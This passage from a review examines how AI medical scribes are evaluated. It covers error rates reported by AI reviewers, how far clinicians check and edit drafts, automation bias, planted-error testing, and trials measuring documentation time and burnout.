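On scribe notes, an AI reviewer can instead report more errors than clinicians do. In a vendor's study by Bergman and colleagues, described by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided flagged them in 6.2%. The AI reviewer may have raised false alarms, or the clinicians may have missed errors. Physicians can't easily settle the question, because they disagree with each other. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged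 whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on Gwet's AC1.

### Reporting a rate from an AI reviewer

An error rate from an AI reviewer should appear with the full instruction, the model's name and version, and its level of agreement with physicians. Without the instruction, a reader can't tell whether "30% of notes" refers to notes with dangerous errors or notes with anything worth correcting. The model's name matters because two models given the same strict instruction reported error rates that differed twofold. The agreement figure should be accompanied by how often physicians agreed with each other, since an AI reviewer can't be expected to match a standard that physicians don't share.

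Physicians should also recheck a random sample, which must include notes that the AI reviewer passed. Suppose the reviewer flags 300 of 1,000 notes. Physicians recheck 50 flagged and 50 unflagged notes, mixed together and unlabelled, against the recordings. They find a clinically significant error in 45 of the flagged notes and 5 of the unflagged ones. The estimated error rate across all 1,000 notes is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 34%.

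If the physicians had checked only the flagged notes, the hospital would have reported 27% and missed about 70 unsafe notes. That estimate comes from 5 errors in 50 notes, so the true number among the 700 unflagged notes could be anywhere from about 30 to 150. Extra physician time is therefore best spent checking notes that the AI reviewer passed.

The hospital should keep these rechecked notes. When it changes the reviewing model or the instruction, it can run the old and new versions on the same notes before it compares one quarter's rate with the next. An earlier version of Fox and colleagues' panel, which used older models and a smaller set of notes, kept 37.3% of the candidates it reviewed, while the final version kept 10.5%. Someone who plotted those two figures as a trend could mistake the change in models and notes for a dramatic improvement in the scribes.

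## Whether clinicians check the draft, and how far they trust it

Hospitals and vendors rely on the clinician's signature to keep a scribe's errors out of the record. *From authoring to editing*, a proposed training framework for junior doctors who use scribes, argues that this safeguard works only if the clinician can spot the errors and actually reviews the draft. It adds that published research addresses neither condition. Researchers have measured related things, such as how much clinicians edit, how long they take and what they complain about.

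### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Evaluations should distinguish stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust, which surveys tend to merge. Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust the tool. Reliance is how they use it, usually measured by how much of the draft remains in the signed note. Calibrated trust means that clinicians check most carefully where the tool makes the most errors.

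A clinician may like a scribe without trusting its drafts. According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), roughly 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) use a scribe, and about 90% of those say they love it. A doctor may love a scribe because it frees them to look at the patient, and still rewrite half of every draft. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who had tried a scribe in a simulation were impressed by its detail but said they would have to review everything before using it.

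High trust in an AI scribe is good only if its drafts are accurate. Doctors who sign poor drafts unread pass on the errors, though rereading every line of a nearly perfect draft wastes time. Average trust is an incomplete measure because it doesn't show which notes clinicians trust.

Suppose 100 drafts contain 10 serious errors, 8 of them in 20 complex visits and 2 in 80 simple ones. Careful reading catches 90% of errors and skimming catches 30%. The clinician has time to read 20 drafts carefully and skims the rest. If the 20 are from the complex visits, about 2 errors remain. If they are from simple visits, perhaps because those patients came first in the morning, about 7 remain. In both cases, the clinician spends the same time on review and relies on the tool equally often.

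### Errors left in signed notes

The quantity that matters for the patient's record is:

errors left in signed notes = errors in drafts × (1 − share caught)

If AI drafts contain 10 serious errors per 100 notes and clinicians catch 70% of them, 3 errors per 100 notes reach the record. A scribe that makes fewer errors can leave just as many in the record if clinicians check its drafts less carefully.

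| Scribe and checking | Serious errors per 100 drafts | Share caught | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scribe, careful checking | 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Better scribe, same checking | 5 | 70% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Better scribe, lazier checking | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| Much better scribe, no checking | 3 | 0% | 0 | 3 |

A manager who saw only that corrections fell from 7 to 2 between the first and third rows might conclude that notes had become safer.

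The share of errors caught also differs by type. If the 10 errors are 6 omissions and 4 false statements, and the clinician catches half the omissions and all the false statements, the overall share is 70%, but every remaining error is an omission. The formula also leaves out errors that clinicians introduce, such as pasting a note into the wrong patient's chart, so an audit should also count errors in signed notes directly.

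The share of notes that still contain errors after review depends on how many drafts have errors and how many of those clinicians repair, and both figures are uncertain. Physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of drafts, while the AI reviewers used by Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3%. If clinicians fully repaired 70% of the affected notes, about 1.6 notes per 100 would still contain a potentially serious error by the first figure, and about 9.4 would still contain at least one error by the second.

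*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites an older finding that human review of notes made with speech recognition cut clinically significant errors by 88%, from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not carry over to AI scribes, because people checking speech recognition output mostly look for garbled words, and a scribe's draft usually reads smoothly even when it is wrong.

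### Comparing the draft with the signed note

The simplest way to study checking is to compare the draft with the final note. At the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of a draft's words. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. These figures came from the vendor, which could supply them for only 960 of the 7,545 notes.

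The vendor's formula divides the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note, so cutting words raises the percentage more than adding the same number. Adding 100 words to a 100-word draft gives 50%, because the final note has 200 words. Cutting 100 words from a 200-word draft gives 100%, because the final note has 100 words. Changing "takes warfarin" to "stopped warfarin" in a 200-word note gives only 0.5%.

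In the Davis data, the edit rate seems to be a poor guide to safety. Physicians rated 26 otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) drafts and gave every one a perfect safety score. Yet otolaryngologists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 drafts with edit data. That is about four times the rate in family practice, where some drafts had safety scores below 2 out of 4. The samples are small and cover only three otolaryngologists, but those doctors were clearly editing for reasons other than safety.

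Clinicians also rewrite a lot in larger datasets. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared 62,811 note sections before and after editing. On average, clinicians deleted about 3.4 sentences per section, replaced 0.8 and inserted 2.6. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they changed the drafts' vocabulary. Most (84.5%) were moderate editors, while 13.5% made changes about eight times as large, probably because they restructured the whole draft.

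Many such edits don't correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 notes and found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed social details such as a patient's transport problems. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which covers AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, separates "global" edits, which most clinicians would make to the same draft, from "personal" edits, which reflect style or a different threshold for including information. Adding a specialist consultation that the draft left out would probably be a global edit. Counting global edits measures correction better than counting changed words, but someone still has to judge which edits are global.

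Editing doesn't guarantee improvement either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) had primary care physicians review notes from consultations they had not conducted, including notes by an AI system that interviews patients. The physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of diagnoses or management plans.

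The most informative comparison includes the visit transcript as well as the draft and signed note. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) collected all three for 248 visits at a Melbourne hospital. Clinicians made 872 additions and 271 deletions, adding about eight times as many words as they deleted. The researchers used a language model to check the additions against the transcript, and 722 (83%) matched something in it.

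Clinicians notice at least some omissions, because most of what they added was information that the scribe had heard and left out. But some of these additions may have been details that another doctor would not have thought necessary. The share of omissions they caught is unknown because the researchers didn't count those that remained in the signed notes. Only 20 clinicians used the scribe, and at least one of the researchers works for the vendor.

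### Unchanged drafts and time spent reviewing

Some health systems track how many drafts clinicians sign unchanged. At Davis, clinicians signed 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) this way. The count could include both perfect drafts that a doctor read closely and flawed ones that nobody read, with no way to tell them apart. UCSF's systems don't verify that physicians read their notes before signing, according to Medical Economics.

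Changes over time in how much clinicians edit drafts are more useful than a single measurement. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes for early signs that physicians have become less vigilant. If a clinician's share of unedited drafts rises from 15% to 60% while audits find the same error rate in the drafts, that clinician is probably checking less.

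Review time also has a weakness, though a different one, because a long interval between opening and signing a note may mean that the doctor took a phone call. A very short interval is more informative. The median draft in the Melbourne study had 168 words, which takes about 42 seconds to read at the 238 words per minute the researchers assumed for an adult reader. A doctor who signs such a note after 10 seconds can't have read it all, unless they read it in the scribe's app before copying it across.

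To estimate the time saved, Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed that doctors read every word of the draft. They didn't observe the reading, so their estimate can't show whether doctors did.

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine Toronto physicians seeing people who acted as patients. After the conversation ended, physicians took 209 seconds to finish the note with a scribe and 155 seconds without one (P = .06). Time spent scrolling rose from 10 to 40 seconds with a scribe, which suggests they were reading. The study's main result, a 69% cut in documentation time, covers typing, handwriting and pasting but not reading, so it leaves out much of the work of checking.

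These physicians knew that four cameras were recording them, so they probably checked more carefully than they would in a busy clinic. In another simulation, cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

### Planting errors in simulated drafts

Evaluators can use planted errors to measure what share clinicians catch in their own drafts, as well as to test a review panel. A physician sees an actor playing a patient, and the evaluator then supplies a draft with, say, one omission, one wrong dose and one invented symptom. The physician edits and signs it as usual, and the evaluator records which errors remain. This test belongs in a simulation, because a planted error that the physician missed in a real clinic would enter a patient's record.

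If physicians catch 28 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 83%. If a scribe makes 10 serious errors per 100 drafts, about 2 to 5 of them could remain after review. The interval is wider if a few physicians reviewed most of the drafts, because one careless reader would affect many of the results.

The estimate is also likely to be too high. Physicians in an experiment expect something to be wrong, and planted errors are usually more frequent than natural ones, which keeps physicians alert. They have also seen only one or two actors that day, while in a real clinic they might have seen twenty patients. Evaluators can reduce these problems by mixing in clean drafts, scheduling a full session and describing the exercise to participants as a test of the software.

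Hospitals will often have to test for themselves how clinicians check a scribe's drafts. Biro (2026), in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, notes that few vendors provide systematic evidence of how clinicians detect errors in their interfaces. The same scribe may also look different in each hospital's record system, so results from one site may not hold at another. Biro recommends local usability tests, including simulations and structured observation.

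### Repeating the measurement at one, six and twelve months

Checking habits can change as clinicians get used to a tool. The studies above cover only two months at Davis and four weeks in Melbourne. A stronger evaluation would repeat the same measures at one, six and twelve months.

A falling edit rate could mean that the vendor improved the software, that clinicians set up better templates or learned to speak their findings aloud, or that they stopped reading the drafts. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator can audit a sample of drafts and signed notes at each time point, or test clinicians with a new set of planted errors.

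The average amount of editing can also change because some clinicians stop using the scribe. Suppose 15 clinicians change 10% of each draft and 5 change 50%, for an average of 20%. If the 5 heavy editors stop using the scribe, the average drops to 10% although nobody has changed how they edit. The evaluator should therefore follow the same clinicians throughout and report how many stopped using it.

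### What UCSF physicians reported

Health systems can also ask clinicians what went wrong. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed two kinds of feedback at UCSF. The first was 428 free-text survey responses from 279 physicians, only 50 of whom used Abridge's scribe, while the rest used other products. The second was comments that physicians submitted in the Abridge app about particular visits.

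Physicians surveyed about the scribe disagreed on its accuracy. Some wrote that it reduced the mistakes and typos that come from typing while listening. Others reported fabricated diagnoses, examination findings, symptoms and medication recommendations, and wrong immunisation records. Some said drafts needed little editing, while others described the editing as a burden. Some praised the scribe for capturing everything, but others found parts of the history or examination missing. Two researchers coded each survey response independently and settled differences with a third.

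Dai and colleagues don't report how many physicians held each view, so the survey shows which problems to look for but not how common they are. It also can't show whether the physicians who trusted the scribe were right to, because nobody checked their notes.

The in-app comments are even less suitable for estimating a rate. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 visits, and 55 of them left written comments on 467 visits, or 0.93%. One physician wrote 151 of those comments. After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, comments about wrong medication names, doses or instructions made up 18.5% of the rest. The next largest group, at 17.2%, was about sleep medicine and seems to come from a single specialist.

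When Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate particular drafts, the physicians gave at least one graded concern for 32% of them. The products and hospitals differ, but the gap between 32% and under 1% is far too large to attribute to better software. Physicians mostly correct errors without reporting them. As Dai and colleagues point out, a lack of comments doesn't mean there are no safety concerns.

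### Why clinicians trust, distrust or abandon a scribe

Interviews explain some of this variation. Cresswell and colleagues collected data from 45 people in the English Midlands, including clinicians, managers, secretaries and vendors. Some clinicians valued the detail in the drafts, partly because a fuller note could protect them in a legal dispute. Others found the style generic and spent a lot of time between appointments cutting irrelevant material and adding missing drug doses. One GP said reading the scribe's account of the last consultation took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes.

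Some primary care staff stopped using the integrated scribe before the pilot ended, largely because its functions were limited, its text was inaccurate and its templates were hard to change. The vendor had to validate and test each change, which caused delays. No participant supported a full rollout of that product at that stage, though most were cautiously optimistic about its future.

In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, some clinicians considered the need to review and edit drafts insignificant, while others gave it as their reason not to use the current version. Medical Economics reports that some UCSF physicians tried a scribe, caught errors and decided they couldn't trust it, and that others disliked having to narrate the physical examination.

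Surveys of current users are also skewed because they leave out people who have stopped using a scribe. In a survey of 598 UK general practitioners, also reported by Medical Economics, 40% were using a scribe and another 23% had used one before. More than a third of those who had ever used a scribe had therefore stopped. Suppose 90% of current users trusted the tool and no past users did. Trust among everyone who had tried it would be 57%. Some past users probably stopped for reasons other than distrust, such as cost or a change of employer, so the true figure would be higher.

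A doctor who stops using an AI scribe may be right that it does little for them, for example because their visits consist mainly of examination or their specialty already uses checkboxes. Evaluators should ask doctors who stop why they did, and compare their reasons with an audit of their drafts.

### Does automation bias apply to a note about your own patient?

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. The evidence for it in medicine is strong, but most of it comes from studies of software that advises on a diagnosis. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI ratings of how suspicious each one looked. Of the 40 ratings, 12 were deliberately wrong. When the rating was wrong, correct readings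 fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The effect is smaller in other work. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong. Accuracy was 63% when they worked alone and 53% when they saw the AI's advice.

Ekstrom considers it an open question whether the findings from decision support carry over to drafted notes. They may not, because errors in a drafted note can be easier to recognize. A radiologist has to judge an ambiguous image, and a wrong rating is hard to refute, but a doctor who has just told a patient to take 500 mg knows that "50 mg" is wrong. The doctor can also easily spot absurd errors like those in the cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, where the stomach drug pantoprazole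 appeared as the Dutch word for "plant care". The Melbourne clinicians' many additions are further evidence that the findings may not carry over.

Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that a doctor who was in the room can still miss errors in the draft. The draft appears only after the visit, so the doctor has to check it from memory, perhaps after several similar patients or at the end of the day. Most of the draft will be right, which encourages a quick look, and the promise of saved time adds pressure to finish. Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the page prompts the doctor's memory. They cite research suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a workable remedy for over-reliance.

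How much the doctor remembers is therefore central, and the evidence on whether scribes help is mixed. A few of the clinicians interviewed by Cresswell and colleagues said that the scribe's summaries, unlike their own notes, didn't bring the consultation back to mind. But clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* said the drafts helped them recall visits in more detail than they would have recorded themselves. Drafts can also shape what clinicians remember. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a scribe recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't, and participants worried that summaries might unduly influence clinicians' reasoning.

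Experience with the tool can make clinicians check less carefully. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, told Medical Economics that after 49 perfect notes he would not be fully attentive to the fiftieth. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, there is a 37% chance that 49 in a row will have none, so such a run is weak evidence that the scribe is safe. Drafts also seem perfect when the doctor misses their errors, so a doctor who overlooks omissions will see a longer run of apparently perfect drafts and have more reason to stop checking.

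Clinicians probably catch wrong statements about their own decisions much more reliably than they catch details missing from the patient's history. Researchers could test this by having physicians see a full session of actors playing patients and review draft notes that contain planted errors. Half the physicians would review each draft straight after the visit, and the other half would review all the drafts at the end of the session. If memory is the main problem, the second group should miss more of the errors, especially the omissions.

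### Directing attention to the risky notes

Wachter suggests marking each draft green when the software is certain and yellow when it couldn't recognize a word or found a contradiction. If the marks were accurate, they would help clinicians judge how far to trust a draft. In the study of selective prediction, the software withheld its advice when that advice was likely to be wrong. This brought clinicians' accuracy on the cases the software got wrong back to 62%, almost the level they reached alone. But withholding advice also increased missed diagnoses.

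*CARE* (2026) tested software that flags possible omissions and fabrications in medical summaries. Three clinicians reviewed documents with and without the flags. Without them, they highlighted 52.2% of the omissions that the software flagged. For review with the flags, the study counted every flagged omission as identified, whether or not the clinician had noticed it. That result therefore measures what the flags made visible, and an evaluation would still have to check what clinicians corrected.

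Flags could increase the number of errors left in signed notes if clinicians stop reading drafts that have no flags. Suppose clinicians who read every draft catch half the omissions, and the software flags 37% of all omissions, the best rate Fox and colleagues achieved on their test notes. Clinicians who still read every draft and also act on every flag would catch about 68%, if the software's misses are unrelated to theirs. If they instead sign unflagged drafts without reading them, they would catch only about 37%.

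## Workload, burnout and satisfaction over months of use

A scribe saves work only if checking and correcting its drafts takes less effort than writing notes from scratch. Researchers have studied clinicians' time and exhaustion more than any other effect of scribes, but their results range from large relief to a few minutes saved a day. Much of that range comes from differences in the measurement tools, the clinicians who took part and how many weeks passed before measurement.

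### What each instrument records and misses

Most studies measure documentation time using the record system's logs of user activity. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in software from Epic, which many US hospitals use, the clock stops after five seconds without activity. If a doctor looks away for a minute to think about a diagnosis, almost none of that minute is counted. Logs also can't separate focused writing from multitasking, and they may miss time clinicians spend editing the draft in the scribe's own app before importing it.

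Studies define after-hours work differently. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of UCSF physicians, counts work in the record system that starts more than 30 minutes after the day's last appointment. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) uses Epic's "pajama time", which begins at 5:30 pm on weekdays. If a doctor's last appointment ends at 4:00 and she writes notes from 4:45 to 5:15, she has done 30 minutes of after-hours work by the UCSF definition and none by Epic's.

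Researchers often scale these times to eight hours of scheduled appointments to compare part-time and full-time clinicians. A doctor who spends an hour on notes for a four-hour clinic counts as spending two hours per eight scheduled hours. A saving of 16 minutes on this scale is therefore 8 minutes on a day with four hours of appointments.

Direct observation can catch work that logs miss. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), five trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians at a Singapore medical centre. With a scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and the share of time with eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. Total time per patient barely changed (13.7 against 13.2 minutes). But nine experienced users are a small group, people may work differently when watched, and observers in a clinic don't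 see notes that a doctor finishes at home.

Questionnaires measure how clinicians feel about their work. The Mini-Z covers burnout, stress and the work environment, and version 2.0 has a total score from 10 to 50, where higher is better. Some researchers use only its burnout question, which is scored from 1 to 5. By convention, anyone who answers 3 ("beginning to burn out") or higher counts as burned out.

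The Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index has one scale for fulfilment and another for burnout, which combines work exhaustion with disengagement from other people. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has six items, including mental demand, time pressure and effort. Researchers studying AI scribes have shortened it to three or four items, so their totals are not directly comparable.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
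|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Active minutes in the record system | Thinking, multitasking, work in other apps |
| Direct observation | Everything a clinician does in a session | Evening work, and habits that change under observation |
| Mini-Z | Burnout, stress and work environment | Whether the scribe or something else caused a change |
| Stanford index | Fulfilment, exhaustion and disengagement | How long the work takes |
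| NASA-TLX | How demanding a task feels | Whether an easier task leaves the whole day easier |

### The UCLA trial: two products and a control group

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reports a trial that Lukac and colleagues ran at the University of California, Los Angeles from November 2024 to January 2025. According to its preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the team recruited 313 physicians through leaders' referrals and department emails, and 238 qualified. One group used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another used Nabla, and a third served as the control. The researchers balanced the groups on earlier note time, burnout and clinic days.

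Physicians with the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so the Nabla group's improvement was only 23 seconds larger. A before-and-after study with no control group would have overstated the scribe's effect as 41 seconds, or 15%. The trial's adjusted estimate is a 9.5% reduction relative to the control group.

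Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the average saving of 23 seconds per note came entirely from those visits, it would be about 78 seconds per scribed note (23 ÷ 0.295).

| Change compared with the control group (95% interval) | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Mini-Z, 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) |
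| Task load, 0 to 400 | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

Physicians with DAX Copilot saved no significant time, yet their well-being improved at least as much as that of physicians with Nabla. A scribe may make the day less tiring without making it shorter, for example because the doctor no longer has to remember details while typing. But everyone in the trial knew who had a scribe, so volunteers may have reported better well-being because they received the tool they wanted, or worse because they did not. Lukac and colleagues treated the well-being results as secondary and called for larger trials at several centres to confirm them.

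### The Wisconsin trial: three waves over 24 weeks

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The 66 participants, mostly physicians, had to be willing to use a scribe, see at least 20 patients a week and own an Apple mobile device. Groups of 22, 21 and 23 got Abridge's scribe in weeks 1, 7 and 13 of the 24-week trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the team's account of its methods, explains that the team chose a stepped-wedge design because UW Health could not practically give the tool to everyone at once.

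The trial had two main outcomes, both from the Stanford index. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that burnout, the combined score for exhaustion and disengagement, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62). Fulfilment rose by only 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28), which did not meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had divided the usual 5% significance level between the two outcomes, so each needed a P value below 0.025, and Wolfe and Welsh list the P value for fulfilment as 0.04.

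Cut-offs can make the same data look more impressive than averages do. Afshar and Baumann report that the share of participants with high work exhaustion (2.33 or above) fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and that the share with high fulfilment (4 or above) rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. However, the average fulfilment score did not change significantly. A small average change can move many people across a cut-off if they start just below it.

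Time on notes fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. After-hours work fell by half an hour, but when the team removed the highest 3% of daily values, the estimate shrank to 0.19 hours and its interval reached zero. Afshar and Baumann attribute these outliers to scaling log data to a standard working day. For example, a doctor with one hour of appointments who works two hours that evening would have 16 hours of after-hours work per eight scheduled hours.

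UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reported that the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day per person. That figure matches the fragile estimate for after-hours time, while the estimate for time on notes was 22 minutes.

Participants in the trial returned 99.7% of surveys, an unusually high rate. They used the scribe in a median of 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA, which may partly explain why burnout fell more than at UCLA.

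Afshar and Baumann also found that the effects lasted throughout the trial. However, no comparison group remained after week 12, so the later estimates depend on clinicians' own earlier scores and on assumptions about how the season affected everyone. By chance, the last wave also started with a higher average burnout score (2.74) than the earlier waves (2.36 and 2.33). The analysis allows for such differences between people, but with only about 22 clinicians per wave, chance could still have had a large effect on the results.

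*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) also used randomisation, with 160 volunteers at Duke University trying two products in a random order. Satisfaction with their workflow rose by 2.51 points on a seven-point scale with one product and by 1.91 with the other. Scores for personal and work-related burnout fell with both, while after-hours time hardly changed. The comparison between products is randomised, but the fall in burnout is a before-and-after result because every participant had a scribe in both periods.

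### Modest savings in minutes, large falls in burnout

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* is the largest controlled study of scribes and clinicians' time. It used a difference-in-differences comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres between June 2023 and August 2025. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues counted anyone who received access to a scribe as an adopter, whether or not they used it.

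| Per eight scheduled hours | Change associated with adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation time | −16.0 minutes (10.0%) | −18.3 to −13.7 |
| Total time in the record system | −13.4 minutes (3.0%) | −17.7 to −9.1 |
| After-hours time | −3.1 minutes, not significant | −6.8 to +0.5 |

Clinicians saved more time on notes than in the record system as a whole, so they probably spent some of that time on messages, test results or reading old notes. The after-hours result is uncertain because it became significant when the team left out either of two centres or used a different statistical method.

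These figures depend heavily on the non-adopters. In the unadjusted data, adopters' documentation time fell by about 7 minutes per eight scheduled hours, while non-adopters' rose by about 7. Those numbers understate the change for adopters, because the "after" period begins for everyone at a centre when the first colleague got a scribe. Still, a good part of the estimated saving is an increase that adopters seem to have avoided, and that part is real only if their time would otherwise have risen too. About three-quarters of the non-adopters came from one centre, Mass General Brigham, but some saving remained when it was excluded.

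Time savings varied widely between groups. Documentation time fell by 26.9 minutes in primary care and by 7.0 in surgical specialties. Women saved 19.9 minutes and men 10.8. The estimated saving for resident physicians was 94.4 minutes, but only 37 of them had adopted a scribe.

These modest savings are hard to reconcile with the best-known burnout result. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed volunteers at six US health systems before they started using Abridge's scribe and 30 days later. The share who counted as burned out fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Participants also reported spending 0.9 fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation, or about 11 minutes less per working day.

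Both results could be accurate because they describe different outcomes. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure burnout, and the UCLA physicians with DAX Copilot reported less exhaustion without saving significant time. The Wisconsin trial also makes it likely that part of the improvement is real.

But the design used by Olson and colleagues probably inflates the effect. The study had no comparison group, and 30 days is too short for enthusiasm to wear off. The second survey put the words "With Abridge" before its questions, which invited people to rate the product. Abridge sent out the surveys at five of the six health systems, and the answers were not anonymous. The two researchers who analysed the data took no money from the company and registered their plan in advance, but that can't correct for bias in the participants' answers.

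Only 272 of the 451 participants (60%) completed both surveys, and the burnout analysis covers 186 people, partly because one health system didn't ask about burnout. If the 40% who did not complete both surveys were as burned out as the others at the start and did not improve, burnout across all participants would have fallen by about 8 percentage points instead of 13.

The cut-off exaggerates the change here too. Average burnout fell from 4.59 to 4.12 on a ten-point scale, or about 10%, while the share of people above the cut-off fell by a quarter.

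Task load also fell more in the uncontrolled study than in the trial. Participants in the study by Olson and colleagues reported a drop equal to 26% of the scale, while the UCLA trial found drops of 8% and 10%. The gap may come partly from question wording, since Olson and colleagues asked only about writing notes, and partly from low use of scribes at UCLA.

Pooled analyses leave it uncertain whether AI scribes reduce workload and burnout. Ekstrom cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate average reduction in documentation workload, but the studies differed widely and were generally of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* covers 13 scribe studies on mental workload and burnout. Its prediction intervals for burnout, which estimate the range of effects a new setting might see, include the possibility of no effect.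 A hospital can't assume that its clinicians will benefit as much as the average study participant did.

### Savings that clinicians feel and savings in the logs

The UCSF study compared physicians' reported time savings with log data. It covered 310 physicians who chose to adopt a scribe, 252 of whom answered a survey about 90 days later. Of those, 86.5% thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but physicians who reported larger savings did not reliably have larger savings in the logs.

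The statistical model predicts that 31% of physicians whose logged time had not changed would still say the scribe had "significantly" reduced it. The prediction rises to only 43% for physicians who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, which is nearly all the time the average physician spent on notes before adoption (22.2 minutes per scheduled hour).

Logged time at UCSF fell on average from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, or about 39 minutes over eight hours. That is more than twice the 16 minutes that Rotenstein and colleagues estimated, although UCSF was one of their five centres. The UCSF figure has no comparison group, which probably explains part of the gap, and it covers only one group of early adopters. Physicians who had been slow at documentation gained the most from using the scribe more often.

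A pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health found an even wider gap between surveys and logs. Before the pilot, 25 of 79 clinicians reported working at least eight hours a week in the record system outside clinic, and after three months only 6 did. But in the logs, time outside working hours fell by just 3.6 minutes a day, from 27.5 to 23.9, which was not statistically significant. Harvey and colleagues analysed the logs only for the 45 clinicians who used the scribe in at least 60% of their notes, who should have saved more time than the rest. They nevertheless conclude in their abstract that the scribe cut time outside working hours.

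Clinicians may misjudge how much time they save because the work has become less demanding. In Hawaii, their average rating of mental demand nearly halved, from 12.3 to 6.6 out of 20, while the fall in burnout (from 59.5% to 50.6% of clinicians) could easily have been due to chance. This relief is worthwhile, but a hospital could cancel it out by treating the time clinicians feel they have saved as free and adding appointments.

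Logs that record only the author's writing time also leave out the extra time colleagues spend reading longer notes. Notes grew by 7% in Hawaii, and *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports a similar pattern elsewhere.

An AI scribe's effect on workload also depends on what it replaces. Wolfe and Welsh describe an emergency department study by Morey and colleagues in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Replacing human scribes with AI could therefore increase clinicians' workload even if it saves money.

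### Ten days, fifty days and thirteen months

An AI scribe can appear to increase or reduce workload depending on when workload is measured. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a study of primary care clinicians in Massachusetts. Ten days after they started using ambient documentation, their after-hours work had risen by 32.1%. By day 50, it was 41.7% below its starting level.

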